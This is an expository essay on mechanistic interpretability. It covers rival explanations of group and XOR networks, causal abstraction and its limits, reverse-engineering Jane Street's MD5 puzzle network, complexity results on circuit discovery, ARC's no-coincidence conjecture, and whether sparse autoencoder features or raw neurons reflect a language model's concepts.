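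In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both descriptions of the neurons were correct. Each neuron's weights come from a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, and are also constant on cosets. But both teams had missed how the neurons work together. The representation's matrices permute a small set of points. In the main example, five points are evenly spaced on a sphere in four dimensions, and the network has neurons for all 25 ordered pairs of points. When no pair is missing, a candidate's score depends only on how it differs from the right answer, so the network works the same way whichever two permutations it is given.

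### What compact proofs settled

Wu and colleagues also wanted a better way to choose between explanations than picking the one that sounds right. They used compact proofs, an approach that Jason Gross and others had introduced earlier in 2024. A program takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation, and computes a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. The guarantee holds even when the explanation is false, though a bad explanation can make it weaker.

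The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates how far the right answer's score exceeds the runner-up's in that network. It then calculates the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the lead is larger than this possible difference, the real network must be right. Running all 14,400 inputs gives the exact accuracy, and guaranteeing 0 per cent takes no work, so the test of an explanation is whether it gives a high guarantee with less work than running every input. If the account of Wu and colleagues is correct, one run of the idealised network is enough to check it for all pairs.

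They trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | not reported |
| Unified account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The 50.4 per cent is an average of two very different groups. The guarantee was close to 100 per cent for about half the networks (at least 95 per cent for 45 of the 100) and 0 for the rest. When Wu and colleagues inspected the failures, they found that many of these networks did not fit the explanation. Some, for example, lacked neurons for certain pairs of points. All 100 networks showed the patterns that the two earlier teams had described, but the failed proofs revealed differences between the networks.

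Passing an experimental test turned out to be weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments of Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset account could not describe, and the results went in the same direction. Experiments like these can refute an explanation, but more than one explanation may pass. With compact proofs, a guarantee of 0 per cent may mean that the explanation is wrong, or only that the program's worst-case assumptions were too pessimistic. Wu and colleagues accept that pessimistic assumptions could be why the coset account did so badly, so their proofs don't show that it is false. The proofs give good reason to believe the unified account for about half the networks and leave the other half without a verified explanation.

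*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) follows the set-up of Stander and colleagues and attempts to compute where training will end up before it starts, using only the multiplication table and the way the permutations act on the inputs. It also covers other tasks, such as predicting aba⁻¹ from a and b. An account that predicts a network's structure before training deserves more trust than one fitted to the finished weights.

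### Swapping values between runs

In the cases so far, the rival explanations were partly wrong or incomplete. Other experiments have produced rival explanations that all pass the usual tests. The strictest of these tests comes from the theory of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's activations can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

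Suppose a network receives four items and has to say whether two comparisons give the same result. One comparison is whether the first and second items are equal, and the other is whether the third and fourth are. A possible explanation is that the network works out each comparison separately and then compares the results, with the result for the first pair held in a particular place in the activations.

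To test this, we run the network on an input whose first pair is unequal and save the activations from that place. We then run it on an input whose first pair is equal and whose second pair is unequal, for which the right output is "no", but replace the activations at that place with the saved ones. Under the algorithm, both comparisons are now "unequal", so the output should change to "yes". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. A perfect score seems like good evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

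### Counting the explanations of one logic gate

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether tests of this kind identify a single explanation. They trained a network on XOR, a logic gate that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could list almost all the candidate explanations.

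They searched in two directions. First, they ran every possible circuit in the network on its own and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for every way to label the neurons in each circuit with simpler gates, such as AND and OR, that fit the activations. Second, they started from formulas for XOR, looked for groups of neurons that might hold the intermediate values, and tested each match by swapping.

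The search for circuits found 85 that worked perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent labellings each, or 45,543 in all. The search from formulas covered only two formulas and found 159 ways to locate them in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each formula. Only these 159 have passed the swapping test, since a labelling just has to fit the activations, but they are enough to show that the network has more than one explanation.

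Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labellings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one labelling. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

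For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tried all 56 formulas of the permitted depth, and the tests ruled out all but four. They also printed all 24 labellings of one circuit in that network, which show where the alternatives come from. One first-layer neuron is a NAND gate (0 only when both inputs are 1) if we count activations above −0.003 as 1, but a NOR gate (1 only when both inputs are 0) if we count only activations above 0.321 as 1. The neuron has three levels of activation, lowest for two 1s, highest for two 0s, and in between for one of each. A logic gate has only two values, so whoever labels the neuron has to group the middle level with either the highest or the lowest.

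### A device with three voltage ranges

Philosophers had already discussed this problem using a simpler device. In an example from Oron Shagrir, a component has two inputs and one output, each of which can have a low, middle or high voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle in every other case. To say which logic gate this is, we have to group the three voltage ranges into two values.

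| Input voltages | Output voltage | If only high counts as 1 | If middle and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The third column is AND and the fourth is OR. The device is the same in both cases, and a better voltmeter would not help, because both interpretations fit every possible measurement. Nir Fresco, Jack Copeland and Marty Wolf, in *The Indeterminacy of Computation* (2021), argue that what a physical system does often leaves open which function it computes. They think a single structure in the brain might serve several functions for this reason.

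One objection, which seems right, is that the device really computes a function with three values, and that AND and OR both simplify it. The first two columns determine the other two, but the first two can't be recovered from either of the others alone. For a neural network, though, the equivalent of the three-valued table is the complete list of activations, which nobody understands. People look for gates and features because they want a simpler description, and there can be several ways to simplify.

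### When the map can be anything

The NAND and NOR readings come from very simple maps, which only split a range of activations in two at a chosen point. For larger networks, researchers search for the map by computer. They usually restrict the search to linear maps, so in effect they look for each variable along fixed directions in the activations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linear maps, and there is evidence that networks store some information non-linearly.

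Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction on the map the test is empty. If the map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. The proof covers swaps with values that come from actual inputs, and needs some further conditions:

- it must be possible to list the inputs, as it is for texts;
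- no two inputs may produce identical activations in any layer;
- every layer must have some activations that lead to each possible output;
- the network must have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues think these conditions are roughly true of real networks, though they mention exceptions.

If a layer's activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from them and calculate the value of any variable in any algorithm. After a swap, the algorithm determines what the output should be. Some activations produce that output, and the map can translate the swapped values into them. The map is then performing the computation that we attributed to the network.

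This also happens in practice. One experiment used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a language model should continue with "Juana". Sutter and colleagues proposed an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names, and trained non-linear maps to find it in Pythia, a family of research language models. The maps found the algorithm even in the two smallest models they tried, which had never learned the task. They also found it, with 100 per cent accuracy, in untrained models with random weights. Those models had no algorithm for the task, and the proof doesn't cover them, since it assumes a network that gets the answers right.

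### Ways to choose between explanations

One remedy is to restrict the maps. With linear maps, Sutter and colleagues found that the test's accuracy rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability, so the result depended on what the model had learned. They say they cannot justify the restriction formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, and they would miss anything a network stores non-linearly. Restricting the maps also doesn't help with the XOR network, whose many explanations already use simple maps.

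Testing the map on unfamiliar cases also helps. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear maps on one set of names and tested them on another, the maps failed. A map that works only for the names it was trained on has probably memorised them. Running the same search on an untrained network is another useful check, because success there means the method finds algorithms whether or not the network has learned them.

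A preference for simplicity would count against maps that are more complicated than the algorithm they are supposed to reveal. Surprise accounting, the Alignment Research Center's method of measuring explanations in bits, makes this preference precise. Even a plain list of answers can count as an explanation under this method if no explanation has a lower total. But two explanations can be equally simple. The 24 labellings of the XOR circuit form twelve mirror-image pairs, in which the NAND and NOR labels of the two first-layer neurons are swapped. The two labellings in a pair are equally long, so no rule based on length could choose between them. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the smallest circuit also left more than one candidate, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a quite different explanation.

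We could also look outside the network to choose between explanations. If the three-voltage device controls a lamp that lights up only at high voltage, it is natural to call the device an AND gate. Shagrir holds that what a system's states represent determines which computation it performs, and this can depend on the system's surroundings. This approach works well for inputs and outputs, such as the auction bids and thermometer readings in the max network, but less well in the middle of a network. There, the next layer multiplies the neuron's exact activation by a weight, so all three levels can affect it, and nothing favours either way of dividing them into two groups.

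Training history has a similar limit. The XOR network was trained only on inputs and correct outputs, with no reference to NAND or NOR. History is more useful for explaining why a network has one structure rather than another. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), for instance, traces the frequencies in addition networks to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which some features prevail because their initial values were favorable.

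Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is a single correct explanation. They write that a network's own internal steps explain its output, and that an account is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's, layer by layer. This standard is stricter than matching outputs, and it gives researchers a reason to reject the Clock if the activations form a disc. However, it doesn't settle whether a neuron computes NAND or NOR, because each matches the neuron's activations once we have chosen a cutoff.

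The remaining option is to accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which start from different quantities and make identical predictions. Someone who calls the neuron a NAND gate and someone who calls it a NOR gate need not disagree if each says where they put the boundary. But the Clock and the Pizza make conflicting predictions about how the distance between a and b affects the activations, so it would have been a mistake to accept both for the same network.

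So a successful swap means nothing unless researchers restrict the maps and test on new cases. Simplicity and history can narrow the choice further, but the XOR results show that more than one explanation can remain. It is then sensible to check whether the remaining explanations predict different effects of some change to the network. If so, an experiment can decide between them. Otherwise, there may be no further fact about which is correct, and a question such as "does this network contain a NOR gate?" has no answer until someone defines what counts as one. In language models, researchers also dispute what individual neurons stand for, and nobody can list all the alternative explanations as Méloux and colleagues did for XOR.

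## A network whose algorithm is known but whose triggering input is not

Someone can know which algorithm a network uses, down to the role of each neuron, and still not know which input produces a particular output. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes such a case. The trading firm built a network by hand and published it, with all its weights, as a puzzle. The network outputs 0 for almost every short text, including the firm's sample input, "vegetable dog". A university student called Alex worked out what the network does, and only later found the text that makes it output something else.

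### From the last layer to MD5

All the weights were whole numbers, so Alex could see that nobody had trained this network. The firm had suggested starting with the last two layers. The second-to-last layer has 48 neurons in three groups of 16, and its biases (constants that neurons add to their weighted sums) contain the same 16 numbers three times over, raised by 1 each time. Let x be one of these stored numbers and v the number that arrives from the rest of the network to be compared with it. The last two layers compute

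ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1).

For whole numbers, this is 1 if v equals x and 0 otherwise. If v is two more than x, for example, the result is 1 − 4 + 3 = 0. The final neuron adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so it outputs 1 only if all 16 numbers match. Each number is an eight-bit byte, so the network turns a text into a 128-bit value and compares it with a stored one.

Alex still had to find out how the other layers, about 2,500 in all, produce that value. He tried to avoid the question by giving the whole network to a program that searches for inputs satisfying a set of constraints. Many neurons only passed a value along, and merging them reduced the problem from about 2 million neurons to 75,000, but the program did not finish. He then worked out the range of values each neuron could take and rewrote the problem as a list of true-or-false conditions with 200,000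 variables. A day of computing reduced these to 20,000 and got no further.

Alex then reasoned that the designers would have wanted a function that a search program couldn't run backwards. The usual example is a hash function, which turns a text into a number of fixed length and is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The layer widths followed a 48-layer pattern that repeated 32 times, which suggested a hash function working in rounds. Alex fed in some texts, computed several common hashes of each with ordinary software, and compared the results with the activations near the end of the network. Of the hash functions he tried, only MD5 matched.

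The network's output matched MD5 on the few texts tested, but it differs for texts longer than 32 characters. Alex spent two days matching neurons to the variables of MD5 and traced the error to the first seven layers, which store the length of the text incorrectly. A length of 384 bits should become the bytes 128, 1, 0, 0, because 384 is 128 + 1 × 256, but the network stores 384, 0, 0, 0. Alex wrote to Jane Street and learned that the error was unintentional, so the network's designers hadn't known exactly which function it computed.

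### Finding the text

Alex now knew the algorithm, including its mistake, and could read the stored value in the biases, but he did not know which text produces that value. A text has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of matching an arbitrary 128-bit value, so finding a match by trial and error takes about 2¹²⁸ (3.4 × 10³⁸) attempts, or roughly 10²² years at a billion attempts per second. Cryptographers no longer consider MD5 secure because they can construct two inputs with the same hash, but this doesn't help find an input for a given hash.

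The designers had made the search much easier by choosing two lower-case English words separated by a space, and they had left hints about this in the puzzle. Alex had already tried a list of 10,000 words, which gives 10⁸ ordered pairs, without success. A list of 100,000 words gives 10¹⁰ pairs, which would take ten seconds at the same speed. He found the answer with a longer list.

Understanding the algorithm let Alex replace 2,500 layers with a short, fast MD5 program. But information about the designers' choice of words, which no analysis of the weights would have supplied, reduced the time needed from 10²² years to seconds.

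### Following from the weights without being known

The weights alone determine, by arithmetic, which texts make the network output 1. Alex could describe the right text as "the two words whose hash is the number in the biases", but he did not know which two words they were, so he could not type them in.

Standard formal theories of knowledge have trouble with such cases. In these theories, a person knows something if it is true in every possible situation compatible with their information. The two words trigger the network in every situation in which it has these weights, so the theories imply that Alex knew the trigger as soon as he had taken in the weights. This is the problem of logical omniscience. Halpern explains in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* that under such theories, people know all logical truths and all the logical consequences of what they know. For example, anyone who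 had learned the rules of chess would know whether White can force a win.

One remedy Halpern examines is algorithmic knowledge. Roughly, a person knows a statement if the procedure they use to answer questions returns "yes" for it. For this to be enough, the procedure must also finish in a reasonable time, because Alex always had the procedure of trying every text.

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work it takes to solve problems, offers a way to add this condition. On this view, knowing an answer requires a feasible way to produce it. Mathematicians know that 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1 is prime, and they could print its digits. A simple program would eventually find the next prime, but it would be strange to call that prime known, since nobody has a method guaranteed to find it in a reasonable time.

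Complexity theorists usually count a method as feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. Trying every text of n bits takes 2ⁿ steps, so each additional bit doubles the work.

How easily a person can answer a question also depends on its form. In an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, a person can easily confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591 but may struggle to name the prime factors of 1,591, although the two answers contain the same information. Similarly, if someone had suggested the right two words to Alex, he could have confirmed them with a single run of the network. Asking which questions about a network a person can answer, and with how much work, is therefore more informative than asking whether they know what it computes.

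What developers can know about a network can depend on how much computation is available to them. No sharp line separates feasible searches from infeasible ones, though a search that would take 10²² years is clearly infeasible. Because the line is vague, a claim that developers are "in a position to know" something about a network should come with an estimate of the work involved.

### What no general method can do

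People sometimes cite Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, as a reason why nobody can determine what an AI system will do. According to the theorem, if some of the functions that programs compute have a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its function has that property. The proof depends on programs that may run forever, since no algorithm can always predict whether a program will stop.

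A finite network with a fixed number of layers always stops. If it also accepts only finitely many inputs, a developer could in principle answer any question about the function it computes by running it on every input, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply directly. In practice, the puzzle network has too many possible inputs for this. It has room for 55 characters, and lower-case letters and spaces alone give about 10⁷⁹ texts of that length.

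The useful question is whether some method is much faster than running every input. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies several questions of this kind. One of them is called "minimum change required". Given a network M that takes n zeros and ones and outputs 0 or 1, an input x and a whole number k, is there an input y that differs from x in at most k places and for which M(y) ≠ M(x)? If an automatic referee rejects a paper, its author might want to know this to find out how few changes would get it accepted. If M is the puzzle network, x is "vegetable dog" written in bits and k equals n, the question is whether any text at all changes the network's output.

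Barceló and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete for networks with several layers of ReLU neurons. NP is the class of problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, as Alex could check a pair of words. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time method for any one of them would yield one for every problem in the class. Nearly all computer scientists believe no such method exists, an assumption they write as P ≠ NP.

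They compared three kinds of model, including perceptrons (single neurons with a yes-or-no output) and decision diagrams (generalised decision trees).

| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features change the output? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do some k or fewer features fix the output, whatever the rest are? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Harder than NP-complete |
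| With some features fixed, how many inputs give the output 1? | Polynomial time | Hard (#P-complete) | Hard (#P-complete) |

The difficulty implied by "harder than NP-complete" and "#P-complete" depends on assumptions like P ≠ NP. The results broadly support the common belief that people can interpret decision trees and single neurons more easily than deep networks. But the counting question is hard even for a perceptron, whose few weights anyone can inspect, and Barceló and colleagues don't claim that computational difficulty is the right definition of interpretability.

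In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied how hard it is to find a circuit, meaning a set of neurons that gives the same output for a given input when the other neurons are absent. They proved that, given a network, an input and a number u, deciding whether there is a circuit of at most u neurons is NP-hard, or at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. They also proved that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can approximate the smallest circuit to any desired accuracy. They argue that researchers have been too quick to assume that a fully observable network must be easy to query.

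The obvious method is to remove neurons one at a time and keep each removal that does no harm. It fails, for example, when a network uses XOR to combine the results of three components, one computing x₂ and the other two both computing x₁. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is x₂. Removing either copy alone changes the output, so the method keeps both, even though removing both would do no harm.

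Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, extended the analysis to many more questions. Finding the smallest circuit remains hard even in networks with few layers, and it is harder still if the circuit must match the network on every input. A researcher can check a circuit on one input by running it, but checking it on all inputs may require an enormous search. This helps explain why circuits that pass tests on some examples often fail on others.

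Some less ambitious problems are easy. One is to find a circuit that reproduces an output and identify one neuron whose removal would break it. If we remove neurons one by one in a fixed order, the circuit works at first and eventually fails, so at some point removing a single neuron breaks it. A binary search finds that point in about 20 tests for a million neurons, because each test halves the remaining range. The resulting circuit may still contain many superfluous neurons. Adolfi and colleagues also show that it is easy to find neurons that respond strongly to every input in one set and to none in another.

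Simas (2026) proved a related result in *Less Is Harder Than More*. Deciding whether a compactly described system can ignore a given input without ever changing its decision is coNP-complete, which means it is as hard as proving that an NP-complete search has no solution. In one experiment, a classifier of handwritten digits received images divided into 16 blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce all its decisions on 510 test images, but 15 were needed for all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible images. Simas could establish this without trying every image because the classifier was a decision tree, which divides the images into a manageable number of groups.

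Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) point out in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that, under cryptographic assumptions, some networks have properties that nobody can find efficiently from the weights.

### Worst cases and trained networks

All these hardness results concern the worst case. If a problem is NP-hard and P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method solves it for every network, but a method may still work for most networks, or for those that training produces. Engineers routinely solve large NP-complete problems with the kind of program Alex used. His program failed on a function that cryptographers had designed to be hard to reverse, and nobody designs language models to resist analysis in this way.

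Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks may have a helpful structure, but they think the evidence so far is against it. Methods for finding circuits often disagree with one another, and many of the circuits they find don't behave like the full network. This could mean that the problem is also hard for trained networks, but it could instead mean that current methods are poor, or that a network has several equally good circuits, as Méloux and colleagues found in a small network trained on XOR.

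A more direct approach is to ask whether surprising behaviour always leaves a trace in a network's structure. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's proposal that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. If 11 per cent of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation. The paper turns this idea into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which are arrangements of logic gates that never give two different inputs the same output.

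Let C be a reversible circuit that takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives C and a string of advice π, such that:

- for every C that has the property, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V(C, π) = 1;
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, there is no such π.

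The property is an outrageous coincidence because so many inputs could violate it. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would have one chance in 2ⁿ of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. The chance that none does is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ),

which for n = 10 is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. A circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones, and the advice could simply point this out. According to the conjecture, every circuit with the property has some feature that advice of a reasonable length can convey to V.

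The 99 per cent figure allows V to make some mistakes, so the advice need only be good evidence. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the advice would amount to a proof, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Most computer scientists doubt that NP = coNP, which would mean that whenever a search of this kind has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. The conjecture matters to the Alignment Research Center because the Center assumes, in its search for mechanistic estimates, that the behaviour of trained networks has explanations. Its researchers write that they might change direction if the conjecture proved false.

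The conjecture, even if true, guarantees only that the advice exists and that V can check it quickly. Finding the advice could be as hard as finding Alex's two words. The conjecture also covers only facts that would be astonishing without an explanation. Whether some pair of English words hashes to an arbitrary 128-bit value may have no explanation shorter than the search itself.

Dunbar and Aaronson wanted a version for neural networks. This requires random networks whose outputs for different inputs are nearly independent, because otherwise an apparent coincidence might not be surprising. Using an approximation for very wide networks, they showed that the function each neuron applies to its summed input must be nonlinear and average zero over normally distributed inputs. ReLU is never negative, so its average is above zero, and the outputs for different inputs grow more alike with each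 layer. Tanh meets both conditions, as does ReLU with about 0.4 subtracted from its output.

The conjecture concerns random tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs, and the property that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of 1s and −1s gives an output whose numbers are all negative. As stated, this property is too common. Each input has one chance in 2ⁿ of giving an all-negative output, so if the outputs were independent, about 37 per cent of random networks would have the property. V could not then accept all of these while rejecting 99 per cent of random networks. The property would be rare if it covered only half of the output numbers.

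Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. They think that if the original conjecture were true, it would be evidence that rare behaviour creates structure researchers can detect. If it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect to find them in AI models. Both inferences extend from random circuits to trained networks, and training might make structure easier or harder to find.

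### Circuits with guarantees

When the network is small, researchers can also do the large computation that a hard problem requires. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for circuits in image classifiers and required a proof that each circuit's scores stay close to the full network's. They join the circuit and the network into one larger network that feeds the same image to both. A verification program then bounds how far the two sets of scores can differ for every image within a small distance of the chosen ones. The method removes a component only if the program proves that the difference stays below a fixed tolerance.

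They compared this with the usual approach, which tests each removal on sample images. They made 100 circuits with each method for each set of images and checked how many stayed within the tolerance throughout the region.

| Images | Sampling: circuits that passed | Sampling: average time | Proof: circuits that passed | Proof: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 46.5% | 0.23 seconds | 100% | 50 minutes |
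| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 0.31 seconds | 100% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 0.11 seconds | 100% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 100% | 3 minutes |

The circuits with guarantees were only slightly larger. On the handwritten digits, they averaged about 16 neurons, compared with 13 for the others. So these trained networks contain small circuits that match the full network throughout a region, but sampling usually misses them.

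Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification programs can't yet handle the largest models. The guarantees also cover only small changes to particular images. Even a perfect guarantee for "vegetable dog" and texts that differ from it by a letter or two would not identify which two words make Jane Street's network output 1.

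## Concepts in the neurons of large language models

Alex could match the neurons of Jane Street's network to the variables of MD5 because the network's designers had given every neuron a function. The neurons of a language model have no assigned functions, so researchers have to work out what each one represents, if anything. For years most of them thought single neurons were the wrong place to look. In October 2026, one of the researchers who had helped establish that view published a long essay arguing that the view was mistaken.

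### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer in turn reads this list and adds to it. A neuron computes its activation from the list, multiplies its own fixed list of numbers by that activation, and adds the result to the residual stream. We can therefore study what activates a neuron separately from what the neuron adds. In many recent models, the activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and the two signs can have different roles. Researchers call each sign a pole of the neuron.

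Researchers usually label a neuron by collecting the passages that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. Often the passages have nothing obvious in common. *DUNE* (2026) gives examples from a small version of Google's Gemma 3, where one neuron responds to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and another to mathematical notation and everyday prose. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A well-known example, in the image model InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

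In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to write descriptions of neurons in the much smaller GPT-2, such as "this neuron activates for military related words". According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), the descriptions matched the behaviour of more than 1,000 neurons well, with a correlation of at least 0.8, but failed for the vast majority.

### Superposition

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron. A layer with n neurons can fit at most n directions at right angles to one another, but if the directions can overlap slightly, the number that fit grows exponentially with n.

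Suppose a layer with two neurons has to store three features. Feature A has the direction (1, 0), B has (−0.5, 0.87) and C has (−0.5, −0.87), so the three point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the two products and applies ReLU.

| Features present | Activations | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
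|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when one feature is present, less well with two, and not at all with three. It therefore suits features that rarely occur together, such as topics, most of which are absent from any given sentence. The first neuron responds to all three features, so its activation alone does not reliably show which of them is present.

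If networks work like this, the features are still in the activations, but someone has to find the directions first.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to find these directions.

1. They run the language model on a large body of text and save the activations of one layer. For each token this gives a list x of n numbers.
2. An encoder turns x into a longer list, f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ). It has m entries, one for each feature, and m is often many times n.
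3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from the features: x̂ = W_d f + b_d. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature.
4. Training adjusts both sets of weights to make the loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

5. A person or another language model looks at the texts on which each feature is active and gives it a label.

The first term of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, so that only a few features are active on any token, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The columns of W_d usually have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise training could avoid the penalty by shrinking every entry of f and lengthening the columns to compensate. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the few largest entries of f.

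In the example with two neurons, an autoencoder whose features point along the three directions can rebuild B exactly with one feature at strength 1, for a penalty of λ. An autoencoder whose features point along the neurons' axes needs two features, at strengths 0.5 and 0.87, for a penalty of 1.37λ. The loss is therefore lower for the three directions than for the neurons.

Many researchers took the resulting features to be the concepts the model itself uses. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, by Goodfire, an AI startup that sells interpretability tools, defines features as "the internal concepts a model uses to generate output".

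### Whether the features belong to the model

The loss does not depend on how the language model uses its activations, an objection raised in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026). In the two-neuron example, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) when A and B occur together. Rebuilding them from the two features adds 2λ to the loss, while a single extra feature pointing in that direction would add only λ. If the pair is common enough, training will add a feature for "A and B", even if nothing in the model treats the pair as a unit.

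In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on using autoencoders to detect prompts with harmful intent, including kinds missing from the training examples. Probes, which are simple classifiers, detected these prompts almost perfectly when trained on the model's ordinary activations. Classifiers that used a small number of autoencoder features handled familiar kinds of prompt but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost some relevant information.

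As a control, Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. An automated labelling procedure rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. A random network has learned no concepts, but it still turns different words into different activations, so an autoencoder can find a feature for a word or a group of words. An interpretable feature may therefore reflect the structure of the text rather than anything the model has learned. The features of trained models can still be meaningful, but interpretability alone is not evidence that a model uses them.

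In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare such results to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. Standard analysis found regions of its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation against explicit alternatives, as statisticians do.

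The reconstruction is also imperfect. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that, with the state of the art in 2024, replacing a single layer's activations with the rebuilt ones typically makes the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Replacing several layers, which researchers would need to do to study how features interact, could make this worse. The model relies heavily on information that the autoencoder leaves out and the features don't describe. Leo Gao largely agreed in a reply, but proposed also judging quality by whether one can state necessary and sufficient conditions for a feature to be active.

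### The case for reading neurons directly

Interest in neurons had already begun to return. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits need no more neurons than autoencoder features, and used neurons to trace how a model carries out various tasks. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire had worked on the original research into polysemantic neurons and started OpenAI's labelling project. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from October 2026, makes the strongest claim. It argues that the field misread its main evidence for superposition, and that researchers can study a network's own neurons without first untangling them.

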